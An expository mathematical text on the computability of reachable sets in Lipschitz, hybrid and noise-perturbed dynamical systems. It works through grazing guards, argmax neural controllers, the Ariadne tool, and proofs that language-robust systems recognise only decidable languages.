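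So for Lipschitz systems a machine can approximate the closure of the reachable set from below, and the chain-reachable set from outside if that set is compact. The jump also occurs in continuous time. The equation ẋ = x² + ε approximated the quartic map near its bottleneck, and its trajectory from −1 stays bounded if ε ≤ 0 but grows without limit if ε > 0. The state at any fixed time still depends continuously on ε near ε = 0.

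### What goes wrong without a Lipschitz constant

Collins uses the equation ẋ = √|x| + ε, with the system starting at 0, to show that continuity of the velocity is not enough. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), which grows without limit near 0, so the velocity has no Lipschitz constant there.

If ε = 0, the system may stay at 0 forever, or it may stay there until any time a ≥ 0 and then follow x(t) = (t − a)²/4, whose velocity (t − a)/2 equals √x. After two seconds, the possible positions fill the interval from 0 to 1.

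If ε is negative, the state moves left and approaches −ε², where the velocity is zero. If ε is positive, the state leaves 0 immediately and stays close to t²/4. After two seconds, the state is within a millionth of 0 for ε = −0.001 but is about 1.014 for ε = 0.001.

Because of this, even approximation from below fails, although it always succeeded for continuous maps. At ε = 0 the state ½ is reachable in two seconds, but a machine that confirmed this from finitely many facts would also confirm it for some small nonzero ε, where it is false. Approximation from outside still works over a finite time. Collins, Bresolin and colleagues (2017) state in *Semantics and computation of the evolution of hybrid systems with ariadne* that a machine can enclose the trajectories of a differential inclusion without a Lipschitz constant. It is enough that the velocity sets are compact and convex, do not suddenly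 grow under small changes of state, and grow at most linearly with distance. In the example, the enclosure after two seconds shrinks towards the whole interval from 0 to 1.

If a ReLU network's output sets the velocity directly, the velocity is continuous because the network has a Lipschitz constant, but a controller that switches between modes can make the velocity discontinuous even when the motion in every mode is Lipschitz.

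### A trajectory that grazes a switching surface

A *hybrid system* moves continuously within a *mode* until its state enters a *guard set*. It then switches to another mode, and a *reset map* gives its new state. Collins and colleagues study an example with the equations ẋ = 2y and ẏ = −1. We can read x as a cart's position in metres and 2y as its velocity in metres per second. The cart starts at −1 with velocity 2 and brakes at a constant rate. Its position after t seconds is −(t − 1)², so it turns round at 0 after one second and is back at −1 after two.

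Now suppose a sensor at position a parks the cart as soon as x ≥ a. With a = 0.001, the cart turns round a millimetre before the sensor and returns to −1. With a = −0.001, it reaches the sensor after about 0.97 seconds and stays there. Moving the sensor two millimetres changes the cart's position after two seconds by almost a metre, and any smaller move across 0 has the same effect. At a = 0, the trajectory *grazes* the guard, touching its edge without entering its interior.

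The quartic map's jump occurs only when time is unlimited, whereas here two seconds are enough. Small design changes do not remove the problem, because if the sensor moves, a cart starting from a slightly different position grazes it.

Jumps also occur where two guards meet. Suppose a state starts at (0, 0) and moves with velocity (1, 1), one mode switch occurs when x ≥ a, and a different one occurs when y ≥ b. The smaller threshold determines the next mode, so the outcome jumps at a = b. A reset that lands on the edge of another guard causes the same difficulty, because a second switch may or may not follow immediately.

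The set of initial states that lead to such jumps often has zero volume, but Collins and colleagues warn that it can be dense in a region, meaning that every state there has one of these states arbitrarily close to it. A small numerical error can also make a simulation take the wrong branch when it passes near a grazing point.

### Two rules for what happens at the edge

A *semantics* for a hybrid system is a rule that determines which trajectories count as solutions. Collins and colleagues prove that no rule for grazing, even one meant to remove the jump, makes the evolution fully computable.

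The parking example shows why. Let S be the set of outcomes after two seconds that the rule assigns to a = 0. If S omits "back at −1", a machine computing outer approximations must eventually exclude that outcome. It does so using only finitely many facts about a, and these also hold for some small positive a, so it would wrongly exclude "back at −1" there too. S cannot omit "parked" for the same reason, so outer approximation requires both outcomes. But if S contains "back at −1", a machine computing lower approximations must eventually confirm it, and would wrongly confirm it for some small negative a, where the cart parks. The same argument applies to "parked", so lower approximation requires S to contain neither outcome.

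The remedy is to use a different rule for each kind of approximation:

| Sensor position | Original rule | Upper semantics | Lower semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | back at −1 | back at −1 | back at −1 |
| 0 | parked | back at −1 or parked | no outcome |
| −0.001 | parked | parked | parked |

Under the *upper semantics*, a trajectory that touches the edge of a guard may either switch or continue, and has to switch only if it would otherwise enter the interior. This makes outer approximations of the finite-time evolution computable if the velocities satisfy the enclosure conditions above, the resets satisfy similar conditions, and the number of switches in any finite time is bounded. The last condition rules out systems that switch infinitely often in a finite time.

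Under the *lower semantics*, a trajectory continues only if it stays clear of the guard or crosses into its interior, because these behaviours persist under small changes. A trajectory that grazes the guard ends. This makes lower approximations computable if the motion is Lipschitz and the machine can detect crossings. For systems whose guards permit switches but never force them, Collins and colleagues prove that both approximations are the best possible from approximate data.

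The lower semantics permits a forced switch on the edge of a guard if the trajectory would enter the interior immediately afterwards. Allowing switches only strictly inside the guard would block every forced switch, because the system has to switch on the edge, before it gets inside. Trajectories that slide along the edge before entering are still a problem, because a small shift makes the system switch either where the slide begins or after it ends, depending on the direction of the shift.

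To exclude sliding, Collins and colleagues require a known time δ such that any trajectory crossing the guard within δ can enter its interior without first running along the edge. One can often verify this using derivatives. When a = −0.001, for instance, the cart reaches the sensor at about 0.06 metres per second, so it crosses. The condition also holds for a single-valued flow if the flow and the function defining the guard are *analytic*, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. ReLU networks are not analytic, because their graphs have corners.

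The way a model is written can also affect what can be computed. Suppose a model forbids continuous motion beyond x = a and permits a switch from x = b onwards, with a = b. If a tool receives a and b as separate approximate numbers, it cannot rule out that a is slightly smaller than b, in which case the system would get stuck before it could switch. A lower approximation must then stop at the threshold. Declaring the switch *urgent* removes this ambiguity, because a single threshold then both ends the motion and triggers the switch.

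The two semantics agree when no trajectory touches a guard tangentially. Collins and Lygeros prove that a machine can compute the finite-time reachable set to any accuracy if the motion is Lipschitz, the resets are continuous, all trajectories cross the guards *transversely* (not tangentially), and no switch happens exactly at either end of the time interval. The last condition is necessary because a reset changes the state abruptly, so approximate data cannot determine the state at the exact moment of a switch. Kim, Mitra and Kumar also assume transversality in *Bounded ε-reachability of linear hybrid automata*. Their algorithm encloses the states of a linear hybrid system at sampled times in polyhedra, then uses these to compute a set in which every state is within ε of a reachable one.

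Sometimes a machine can prove that a system reaches a target even though the trajectory grazes a guard. *Computing controllable sets of hybrid systems* (Collins, 2008) gives an example in which the state starts at (−1, 0) and moves right at speed 1, with a vertical drift α close to 0. The guard is the region y ≥ x², and a switch adds 2 to x. If α is zero or slightly positive, the trajectory meets the guard near (0, 0) and jumps to a point near (2, 0). If α is slightly negative, the trajectory misses the guard and reaches (2, 3α) two seconds after passing it. Both trajectories enter a target disc around (2, 0), so the machine can prove that some solution reaches the target without being able to produce any trajectory that is certainly a solution.

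### Controllers that choose the action with the largest output

Many neural controllers choose from a list of actions, such as "left" and "right", by computing a score for each action and taking the one with the highest score. Such a controller is a *classifier*, a function from states to a finite list of classes. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* that a classifier on a box of inputs is continuous only if it is constant.

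Their proof uses the fact that a box is *connected*, meaning that we cannot split it into two nonempty sets that are both open relative to the box. Actions have no intermediate values between them, so a continuous classifier must give the same action throughout some neighbourhood of each state. The states with the action "left" therefore form an open set, and so do the remaining states. A continuous classifier cannot give both "left" and some other action, because these two sets would then split the box.

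Since every computable function is continuous, no machine can compute a nonconstant classifier from names of its inputs. This holds for every network, regardless of size or training. The scores are computable, and the only difficulty is comparing them at a tie. With two actions, the controller has to test whether the difference between the scores is positive, which is the same problem as deciding whether x > 0 for a real number x.

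Letting the controller return the set of all actions with the highest score, rather than a single action, fixes this problem. A machine can compute outer approximations of this set by removing an action as soon as it confirms that another has a strictly higher score. It can remove an action for a whole cell of states at once by checking that the action's highest possible score in the cell is below another action's lowest possible score there. It then computes the cell's image under each remaining action. The search for certificates works as before, because it already covers loops with several possible next states.

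Zhou and colleagues study set-valued versions of classifiers. They call such a version robust if a sufficiently small enlargement of the set of inputs adds no classes. Every classifier has a tightest robust version. For a classifier that gives one class up to 0 and another above 0, this version returns both classes at 0 and only the original class everywhere else. They prove that every robust version of a nonconstant classifier returns several classes somewhere. It is an open problem whether a machine can compute the tightest version in general.

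Allowing all tied actions can give a larger set than the tightest robust version, because the scores of a ReLU network can tie on whole regions. For example, the scores max(x, 0) and max(2x, 0) are equal for every x ≤ 0. If the software always chooses the first action at a tie, the classifier is constant for x < 0, and its tightest robust version returns only that action there. A machine that receives only names of the scores has to keep both actions, because an arbitrarily small change in the scores could make either score the higher one.

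With this repair, the verifier cannot prove some true statements. Suppose there are docks at −1 and 1, the scores for "left" and "right" are −x and x, and each action moves the cart by 0.1 until it docks. The software chooses "right" at a tie, so a cart released at exactly 0 goes to the dock at 1. The set-valued loop can also go left, so its outer approximation includes both docks. If the left dock is closed, the verifier cannot prove that this cart avoids it. This reflects a real sensitivity to the starting position, because a cart released slightly to the left of 0 does go there.

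Lower approximations lose information too. They can use an action only where its score is strictly the highest, since a tied action may be unavailable at neighbouring states. From 0.05, a machine can confirm that "right" has the highest score and that the cart reaches 0.15, 0.25 and so on. From exactly 0, it can confirm only that the initial state is reachable. The machine can still prove that the cart reaches a target if every tied action leads there, as in the example with the disc.

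In continuous time, the system may have no trajectory if we allow only the tied actions. Suppose the controller always pushes the cart towards 0, with velocity −1 on the right and +1 on the left. At 0 both actions tie, but neither velocity can carry the cart away, because the controller would immediately push it back. The cart has to stay at 0 with velocity 0, which is the average of the two. We therefore also allow all mixtures of the tied velocities, which gives the convex sets needed to enclose the trajectories. Modelling the actions as modes of a hybrid system would not help, since the cart would switch infinitely often at 0.

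A digital controller that chooses an action at fixed times and holds it until the next choice avoids this complication. If h is the time between choices, the system reaches its next state by following the chosen action's flow for time h. If the motion under each action is Lipschitz, a machine can compute these flows, and only the choice of action has to be set-valued.

### What the Ariadne tool implements

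Ariadne is a C++ tool for analysing nonlinear and hybrid systems. In 2005 Collins and Lygeros observed that most tools for hybrid systems used floating-point arithmetic without controlling its errors. *Effective Computation for Nonlinear Systems* (Collins, 2007) describes how Ariadne's numerical core follows computable analysis instead. A test, such as whether two boxes are disjoint, returns "true", "false" or "indeterminate". "Indeterminate" means that the current precision does not settle the question, so the program always gets an answer and can try again with more digits.

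Ariadne supports ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, floating-point numbers of adjustable precision, exact fractions and computable real numbers. Its floating-point operations return intervals that contain every possible result. These intervals guarantee correctness, but boxes alone can give poor approximations. If a map rotates a square by 45 degrees and the program encloses the result in an upright square, the width grows by a factor of √2. After eight such steps the original square has made a full turn, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. Ariadne therefore also uses *zonotopes*, the shapes obtained by applying a linear map and a shift to a cube, possibly of higher dimension. Rotating a zonotope gives another zonotope, so the program doesn't have to enclose it in an upright box at each step.

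To verify safety, the tool runs the discrete case's grid search for certificates and checks that the search stays within cells inside the safe set. To disprove safety, it looks for a small box that meets the initial set and whose image after some number of steps lies entirely outside the safe set.

Collins and colleagues report that Ariadne also implements their theory of hybrid systems. To simulate a trajectory near a grazing point, they propose following every possible continuation and recording its mode switches and their times. This is practical only if the trajectory meets such points at separate moments, since otherwise the branches form a continuum. They also recommend using derivatives to locate crossings efficiently, although derivatives do not change what is computable in general. *Computing Reachable Sets of Differential Inclusions*, by Gonzalez and Collins, gives a method that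 rigorously encloses the reachable states of a differential inclusion, with a high-order error in each time step and a uniform error bound over a finite time.

Even when a reachable set is computable, computing it may be impractical. Collins and Lygeros expected even highly optimised algorithms for general nonlinear hybrid systems to be useful only for systems that are highly robust or have few state variables.

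## Why robust systems decide only what computers can decide

The simulations of Turing machines in bounded regions need states with infinitely many correct digits. No physical system has such states, so many verification researchers suspected that undecidability comes from idealised models and disappears once a system has noise. In *Robust computations with dynamical systems* (2010), Bournez, Graça and Hainry proved this for one precise definition of noise.

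### The conjecture that noise removes undecidability

A bounded region can hold only finitely many states at least a fixed distance apart. Encoding the unlimited memory of a Turing machine in such a region therefore puts some memory contents arbitrarily close together, where any noise can make them indistinguishable. Fränzle (1999), in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, concluded that the known undecidability results were artefacts of an overly idealised model. This doesn't show that reachability is decidable for noisy systems, because some other proof of undecidability might still hold with noise. Fränzle conjectured that reachability is decidable for many realistic kinds of noise.

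Fränzle also gave a method for hybrid systems with linear or polynomial rules. Fränzle, Chen and Kröger (2019), in *In Memory of Oded Maler*, later described it as two searches that run in parallel. One looks for a path to the unsafe states. The other tries smaller and smaller values of ε and looks for a proof of safety based on the states that the ε-perturbed system can reach. For each ε, this search ends after finitely many steps because a bounded region cannot hold infinitely many states that are all at least ε apart. The method fails to halt only if the system is safe without noise but unsafe with any noise, however small.

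The conjecture is false for some other kinds of imprecision. In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000), Henzinger and Raskin studied hybrid systems that cannot distinguish two runs if the same events happen in the same order at almost the same times. They encoded each computation of a machine in a bundle of similar runs instead of a single run, and reachability remained undecidable. The imprecision in their model affects which runs count as accepted but adds no error to the motion.

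Random noise gives different results again. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports a theorem by Maass and Orponen that bounded random noise reduces many analogue models to the power of finite automata, machines with a fixed finite memory. By contrast, Asarin and Collins found that Turing machines with small random errors can solve even the halting problem in the limit as the errors tend to zero. According to the survey, researchers have not agreed on a realistic noise model.

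Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, allowed an arbitrary error at every step and let the maximum size of the errors tend to zero. In a Turing machine, the noise may rewrite any tape cells more than n places from the head before each step, so the noise shrinks as n grows. In a piecewise affine map, which applies a different linear rule plus a constant in each of finitely many regions, the noise may move each new state by up to ε. For both models, and for two kinds of hybrid system, they showed that it is co-semi-decidable whether one state can reach another however small the noise is. Without noise, the same question is semi-decidable. If small noise never changes the answer, the two questions have the same answer, so reachability is decidable.

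Bournez, Graça and Hainry extended this result from piecewise rules, which may be discontinuous, to all computable Lipschitz systems in a bounded region.

### A dynamical system that accepts words

To compare a dynamical system with a computer, Bournez and colleagues use it to answer yes/no questions about *words*, which are finite strings of 0s and 1s. A *language* L is a set of words. The system's state x is a list of d numbers between −1 and 1, or a point in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. We write ‖x‖ for the largest absolute value among the coordinates of x. The map f sends the cube into itself, is computable and has a Lipschitz constant K.

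A word w = w₁…wₙ becomes the number

ν(w) = (2w₁ + 1)/4 + (2w₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2wₙ + 1)/4ⁿ.

The encoding ν is the base-4 code with digits 1 and 3 that also stores tapes in iterated networks. The word 01, for example, becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The system starts at the point (ν(w), 0, …, 0, 1) and accepts w if its trajectory enters the *accepting zone*, where ‖x‖ ≤ 1/4. If it does not accept w, the whole trajectory must stay where ‖x‖ ≥ 1/2. The language L of the system is the set of words it accepts.

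A verifier can treat each word as a description of an initial state and the accepting zone as the unsafe region. The system then accepts a word exactly when the loop enters the unsafe region from that initial state.

The gap between 1/4 and 1/2 makes acceptance detectable. If a machine computes ‖x‖ with an error below 1/8, the result is below 3/8 in the accepting zone and always above 3/8 on the trajectory of a word outside L. Without the gap, a trajectory could touch the edge of the accepting zone, and the machine would have the same difficulty as in testing x > 0 at x = 0. The requirement applies only to exact trajectories, so perturbed ones may enter the gap.

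The state space has to be bounded because errors in an unbounded one need not change the result of a computation. A ReLU network can simulate a two-counter machine if its state may grow without limit. We can make this network tolerate errors by applying a staircase function to each coordinate before every step of the loop. The function sends every number within 1/4 of a whole number to that whole number and rises linearly in between, so it removes any error of up to 1/4 from the previous step. The loop is still Lipschitz and gives the same answers with errors of up to 1/4 at every step, yet its halting problem is undecidable. Bournez and colleagues cite a similar construction with smooth maps. If we map the unbounded space into a cube, the points that represent large whole numbers crowd together, and an error of fixed size eventually covers many of them.

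### The language of a perturbed system

In the ε-perturbed system, each new state may lie up to ε away from f of the previous one, as long as it stays in the cube. Let L_ε be the set of words from whose starting points at least one ε-perturbed trajectory enters the accepting zone. A smaller ε allows fewer trajectories, so L_ε shrinks or stays the same as ε decreases. Let L_ω be the set of words that belong to L_ε for every ε > 0. An exact trajectory is also a perturbed one, so

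L ⊆ L_ω ⊆ L_ε for every ε > 0.

A system is *language-robust* if L = L_ω. Since L_ω always contains L, this is a condition only on the words the system does not accept. For each of these words, there must be an ε > 0 so small that no ε-perturbed trajectory enters the accepting zone. This ε may depend on the word and may get arbitrarily close to zero as the words get longer.

Equivalently, a word w is in L_ω exactly if the chain-reachable set of its starting point meets the accepting zone. If perturbed trajectories with smaller and smaller errors enter the zone, their entry points accumulate at some point of the zone, because the zone is compact, and this point is chain-reachable. Asarin and Bouajjani took the idea of letting perturbations shrink to zero from Anuj Puri's work on timed automata, and they note that Kloeden and Kozyakin independently used it to study numerical methods for chaotic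 systems.

### The proof with a finite automaton on a grid

The main step of the proof is to show that L_ω is co-semi-decidable. Bournez and colleagues do this by approximating the perturbed system with finite automata. For each whole number n, they divide the cube into (2n)ᵈ cells with sides of length 1/n. These cells are the states of the automaton.

*Transitions.* Let c be the centre of a cell. Every point x of the cell is within 1/(2n) of c, so f(x) is within K/(2n) of f(c). Since f is computable, a machine can find a rational point a within 1/n of f(c). Now suppose the system moves from x to y with an error of at most 1/n. Then

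‖y − a‖ ≤ ‖y − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ + ‖f(c) − a‖ ≤ 1/n + K/(2n) + 1/n = (K/2 + 2)/n.

The automaton may therefore move from this cell to any cell that has a point within (K/2 + 2)/n of a. We can take K to be rational, so a machine can determine these cells by exact arithmetic.

The automaton starts in any cell that contains the starting point of w. It accepts w if some sequence of transitions leads to a cell that meets the accepting zone. L*ₙ is the set of words it accepts. Since there are only finitely many cells, a machine can decide whether w is in L*ₙ by listing all the cells that the automaton can reach.

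*The automaton covers every trajectory with errors up to 1/n.* If such a trajectory leads from the starting point of w into the accepting zone, we can choose a cell for each of its states that contains that state. By the inequality above, the automaton can move from each of these cells to the next. The last cell meets the accepting zone, so the automaton accepts w. Hence L_{1/n} ⊆ L*ₙ.

*Every accepting path of the automaton corresponds to a trajectory with slightly larger errors.* Take the starting point of w, then any point in each of the following cells, and finally a point of the accepting zone in the last cell. We have to bound the error in a step from x to y, where x lies in a cell with centre c and y in the next cell. That next cell has a point z within (K/2 + 2)/n of a, and y is at most 1/n from z. Therefore

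‖y − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖y − z‖ + ‖z − a‖ + ‖a − f(c)‖ + ‖f(c) − f(x)‖ ≤ 1/n + (K/2 + 2)/n + 1/n + K/(2n) = (K + 4)/n.

Together, the two inclusions are

L_{1/n} ⊆ L*ₙ ⊆ L_{(K+4)/n}.

The paper widens the transitions by (K + 2)/n and gives (K + 3)/n as the size of the larger errors. With that widening, the calculation above gives (3K/2 + 4)/n instead. The difference does not affect the theorem, which only requires that the errors shrink to zero as n grows.

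*L_ω is co-semi-decidable.* If w is in L_ω, it is in every L_{1/n}, so every automaton accepts it. Conversely, if every automaton accepts w, then w is in L_{(K+4)/n} for every n, and so in L_ω. So a word is outside L_ω exactly when the automaton for some n rejects it. A machine can try n = 1, 2, 3, … in turn and halt at the first rejection.

*L is semi-decidable.* A machine follows the exact trajectory of w step by step, computing each ‖xₖ‖ with an error below 1/8, and halts when a computed value is below 3/8. It halts if the trajectory enters the accepting zone, and because of the gap it never halts on a word outside L.

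If the system is language-robust, L and L_ω are the same set. This set is both semi-decidable and co-semi-decidable, so it is decidable. An algorithm runs two searches in parallel, one simulating the trajectory and the other trying finer and finer grids, and one of them must halt.

The theorem concerns a single system, so K and the program for f can be part of the algorithm. The same procedure works for all such systems if it takes both as inputs. In discrete time, K is convenient but unnecessary, because a machine can compute a bound on how much any computable function on the cube varies within a cell, and this bound can replace K/(2n).

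Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, rewrote the grid argument for reachability between two points. They found the 2001 proof ambiguous about whether a transition of the automaton stands for one step of the system or several. Their proofs of unreachability resemble the certificates for chain-reachable sets. Each proof is a set that contains the starting point but not the target, and that the system cannot leave if the error at each step is below some ε. When the grid automaton rejects a word, the cells it can reach form such a set for errors up to 1/n.

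The theorem also explains why simulations of Turing machines in bounded regions are fragile. If a computable Lipschitz system in the cube recognises an undecidable language, it cannot be language-robust. For some word that it does not accept, arbitrarily small errors can lead it into the accepting zone, however the tape is encoded.

### The automaton for the cart

The cart with f(x) = x/2 shows how the automaton works. The cart starts at 0.9, and the target, which takes the place of the accepting zone, is all positions from −1 to −0.5. The exact trajectory stays positive, so it never reaches the target. Here K = 1/2, so the automaton widens its transitions by 2.25/n.

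With n = 8, the cells are 0.125 wide and the starting cell runs from 0.875 to 1. Its centre 0.9375 moves to about 0.469, and the widening is about 0.281. The automaton can therefore move to any cell that meets the interval from 0.1875 to 0.75. If we always follow the lowest possible cell, we get the path

[0.875, 1] → [0.125, 0.25] → [−0.25, −0.125] → [−0.5, −0.375].

The last cell touches the target at −0.5, so the automaton accepts and the grid does not exclude the target.

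Errors of up to 1/8 in each step are not dangerous, because the cart still always stays above −0.25. The accepting path only shows that the cart can reach the target with errors of up to (K + 4)/8 = 0.5625. For example, the cart could move from 0.9 to 0.45 − 0.5625 = −0.1125, and from there to about −0.62.

With n = 16, the starting cell runs from 0.875 to 0.9375 and the widening is about 0.141. The automaton can reach all cells between −0.3125 and 0.625. From the lowest of these, whose centre is −0.28125, it can move only to cells that meet the interval from −0.28125 to 0, so it reaches no lower cell. No reachable cell meets the target, so the automaton rejects. This proves that the cart avoids the target even if each step has an error of up to 1/16.

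| n | Lower bound on positions with errors up to 1/n | Lowest point of the cells the automaton reaches | Target [−1, −0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.25 | −0.625 | not excluded |
| 16 | −0.125 | −0.3125 | excluded |
| 32 | −0.0625 | −0.15625 | excluded |

The lowest reachable cell on each of these grids begins at −5/n, so a fine enough grid excludes any target that lies entirely below 0. As with the wall at 0, no grid excludes a target that includes 0.

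### The theorem in continuous time

For a differential equation ẋ = f(x), the ε-perturbed system consists of all motions whose velocity differs from f by at most ε at every moment. Bournez and colleagues reduce this case to the discrete one by sampling the state once per time unit. The time-1 flow g = Φ₁ is computable and has Lipschitz constant e^K if f has Lipschitz constant K, so the grid automaton works for g.

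The reduction is correct only if the perturbed languages of the differential equation match those of g. They do not match in general, although the paper states that L_ε is the same for both systems at every ε. For example, a cart that starts at 0.9 and has velocity ẋ = −x never gets below −ε with velocity errors of up to ε, because at −ε its velocity is ε, which cancels the worst error. Under the sampled map g(x) = x/e, with position errors of up to ε per step, the cart can come arbitrarily close to −1.58ε.

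The theorem needs only the weaker fact that small errors in one system correspond to small errors in the other. A velocity error of ε changes the state after one time unit by at most (e^K − 1)ε/K, so every ε-perturbed motion gives a perturbed trajectory of g with errors of at most this size. Conversely, suppose a step of g has an error vector e of length at most δ. We can follow the exact motion and add t·e at time t, so that the whole error is present after one time unit. The velocity of this path differs from f by at most (K + 1)δ, so the error sizes in the two systems match up to a constant factor.

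Near the edge of the cube, adding t·e may take the path outside. There we can follow the exact motion until √δ before the end of the time unit and then move in a straight line to the required state. The line stays inside because the cube is convex. Moving along it requires a velocity error proportional to √δ, which still tends to zero with δ, so L_ω does not change.

Sampling can also miss an accepting run. Suppose the state starts at (0, 1) and goes around the circle with centre (0, ½) and radius ½ once per time unit. It passes through the origin after half a time unit, so the system accepts. But the state is back at (0, 1) at every whole time unit, so the sampled system never accepts. The paper's proof assumes that an accepting trajectory stays in the accepting zone once it enters, but the definition of acceptance does not require this.

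If no exact trajectory leaves the accepting zone, the algorithm only has to check the motion at the samples. A perturbed motion that enters the zone between two samples can then continue without error, which keeps it in the zone until the next sample. Without this condition, the algorithm also has to check the motion between samples, as Collins does when he computes reachable sets in continuous time.

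With these changes, the same proof works. L is semi-decidable because a machine can follow the exact motion closely enough to detect acceptance, and L_ω is co-semi-decidable because of the automata for g. Therefore, a language-robust differential equation in the cube also decides only what a computer can decide.

### How small errors can act as a timer

L_ω is not always decidable, even though noise destroys the exact digits that a simulation needs. For every semi-decidable language A, Bournez and colleagues construct a computable system for which L_ω is the complement of A. The system is smooth, meaning that f has derivatives of every order. If A is the set of inputs on which a universal machine halts, no algorithm can decide L_ω.

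The construction starts from a smooth differential equation with three state variables that simulates a Turing machine halting exactly on the words in A. Bournez and colleagues add a fourth variable h, the height, which starts at 3. While the simulation runs, the exact system leaves h unchanged. If the simulated machine halts, the system pushes h upwards and never accepts. If h ever falls below 2, the system moves further down and then into the accepting zone.

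Suppose first that w is not in A. The simulation never halts, so h stays at 3 in the exact system. With an error of ε in its velocity, h can fall at rate ε while the simulation continues without error. After 1/ε time units h reaches 2, and the system goes on to accept. This works for every ε > 0, so w is in L_ω.

Suppose that w is in A and the simulated machine halts at time t. If ε is small enough, every ε-perturbed trajectory stays close to the exact one up to time t, and h falls by at most εt, which is much less than 1. The system then detects that the machine has halted and pushes h upwards, so it does not accept w. Hence w is not in L_ω.

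The noise acts as a timer that runs out after 1/ε time units, and the system accepts a word if the machine has not halted on it by then. This time limit grows without bound as ε tends to zero, so the system accepts a word for every ε only if the machine never halts on it.

The paper's formula needs a small correction. Its upward push fades to zero at h = 4, where errors could hold the state, move it out of the halting region and bring it back down. Making the push continue past this height fixes this.

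Asarin and Bouajjani had used the same idea for their models. In their Turing machine version, noise may write a special symbol far out on the tape, and the machine accepts when it finds this symbol. They can assume that a machine that never halts visits cells arbitrarily far away, so it eventually finds the symbol, however far out. A machine that halts visits only finitely many cells, so noise beyond them has no effect.

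The exact smooth system accepts no words, because h never falls when there are no errors. Its language L is therefore empty, and an algorithm that always answers "no" decides it. This system is not language-robust, so although the theorem shows that language-robustness is sufficient for decidability, it is not necessary.

Conversely, the journal version, *Computation with perturbed dynamical systems* (2013), proves that every decidable language has a computable system that recognises it robustly. The Turing machine model makes this plausible, because a machine that halts on every input uses only finitely many cells in each run, so noise far enough out on the tape never changes its answer. The abstract sums this up as an equivalence between robustness and decidability. This equivalence concerns languages, since a system that isn't robust can recognise the same language as one that is.

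### Robustness as a promise

To use the theorem, a verifier has to assume that the system is language-robust. Computer scientists call such an assumption a *promise*. The algorithm is guaranteed to halt only on inputs that satisfy the promise, and the user is responsible for making sure they do.

No algorithm can check this promise for every system. The system with the timer has an empty language L, while L_ω is the complement of A. The system is therefore language-robust exactly if A contains every word, that is, if the simulated machine halts on every input. No algorithm can determine this for all machines. The question remains undecidable when restricted to a single word w, because the answer for w stays "no" under small errors exactly if the machine halts on w. Fränzle and colleagues also conclude that robustness is undecidable for linear hybrid automata. They consider this a minor obstacle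 in practice, since a design that meets its requirements only when there is no noise at all may well be a bad design.

If the promise fails, the algorithm still never gives a wrong answer. It outputs "yes" only after finding that the exact trajectory is accepting, and "no" only after finding a grid that rules out acceptance even with errors. It halts on words in L and words outside L_ω, but on a word in L_ω that is not in L, both searches run forever.

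The algorithm can run forever even when the gap between the trajectory and the target is wide. Under the quartic map f₀, the trajectory from −1/4 stays at least 0.25 away from a target that begins at 0.25, but arbitrarily small errors can carry the state into the target, so neither search halts. However long the algorithm has run, the user cannot tell whether it is about to halt or will run forever.

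In *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems*, Graça and Zhong (2024) construct a smooth, computable differential equation with a stable equilibrium whose *basin of attraction*, the set of initial states from which the system tends to the equilibrium, is not computable. The basin remains non-computable when the equation changes slightly. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a different kind of robustness, that the answer for each individual word survives small errors, and also assumes that the motion takes place in a bounded region.

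The proof also gives no bound on how fine the grid must become before the algorithm halts. Blanc and Bournez obtain such bounds by assuming stronger, quantified forms of robustness. Blanc (2026) proves in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that, under some further hypotheses, the problem is as hard as any problem solvable within their memory bound.

A verifier who accepts a fixed tolerance does not need the promise. Suppose ε₀ is the smallest error bound per step that matters in practice. The verifier chooses a whole number n ≥ (K + 4)/ε₀ and runs only the automaton for this n, which always halts. If the automaton rejects, the system avoids the target even with errors of up to 1/n in each step. If it accepts, its path gives a trajectory that reaches the target with errors of at most ε₀. For the cart and a tolerance of 0.1 metres, n = 45 is enough.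 When the smallest error that leads to the target lies between 1/n and ε₀, the automaton may accept or reject, and either answer is correct in the sense just described.

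## Three definitions of robustness and how much each demands

Collins's theorem applies to set-robust systems, and the theorem of Bournez, Graça and Hainry to language-robust ones. Asarin and Bouajjani used a third condition, which Blanc and Bournez extended from piecewise affine maps to computable systems in general. A system is *relation-robust* if, for all points x and y with rational coordinates, x reaches y without errors whenever it reaches y under errors of size ε for every ε > 0.

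All three conditions compare the exact system with the same limit, taken as the errors shrink. Blanc notes that researchers have discovered this limit several times under different names, including chain reachability. The conditions differ in which answers must stay the same despite the errors.

| Condition | Answer that has to survive | Starting states |
|---|---|---|
| set-robust | the closure of the reachable set | one given initial set |
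| language-robust | whether the trajectory enters a fixed accepting zone | all points that encode words |
| relation-robust | whether the trajectory hits a given point exactly | all rational points |

### The halving map

Let f(x) = x/2 on the interval from −1 to 1, and start at 1. The trajectory 1, ½, ¼, … never reaches 0. If each step can have an error of up to ε, the trajectory can reach 0, because once the state is below 2ε, the next exact state is less than ε away from 0 and a single error can move it there. This holds for every ε > 0, so the map is not relation-robust.

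This is the docking cart's map. It is set-robust because each step halves all earlier errors, so small errors add only the limit 0 to the trajectory.

Relation-robustness can even depend on whether a limit is rational, which would not matter to an engineer. The map g(x) = x/2 + 1/x on the interval from 1 to 2 is Newton's method for computing √2. Like the halving map, it at least halves distances and sends rational numbers to rational numbers. From a rational starting point, its trajectory approaches √2 without reaching it, just as the halving map's trajectory approaches 0. But the definition covers only rational targets, which excludes √2, so g is relation-robust.

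Relation-robustness, if extended to all real points, implies set-robustness from every state, because the reachable set from each state x then equals the chain-reachable set from x, which is closed. Set-robustness from every starting point of a word in turn implies language-robustness. If the system does not accept a word, its exact trajectory stays where ‖x‖ ≥ 1/2, and so does the trajectory's closure. By set-robustness, the chain-reachable set also stays there, so it does not intersect the accepting zone.

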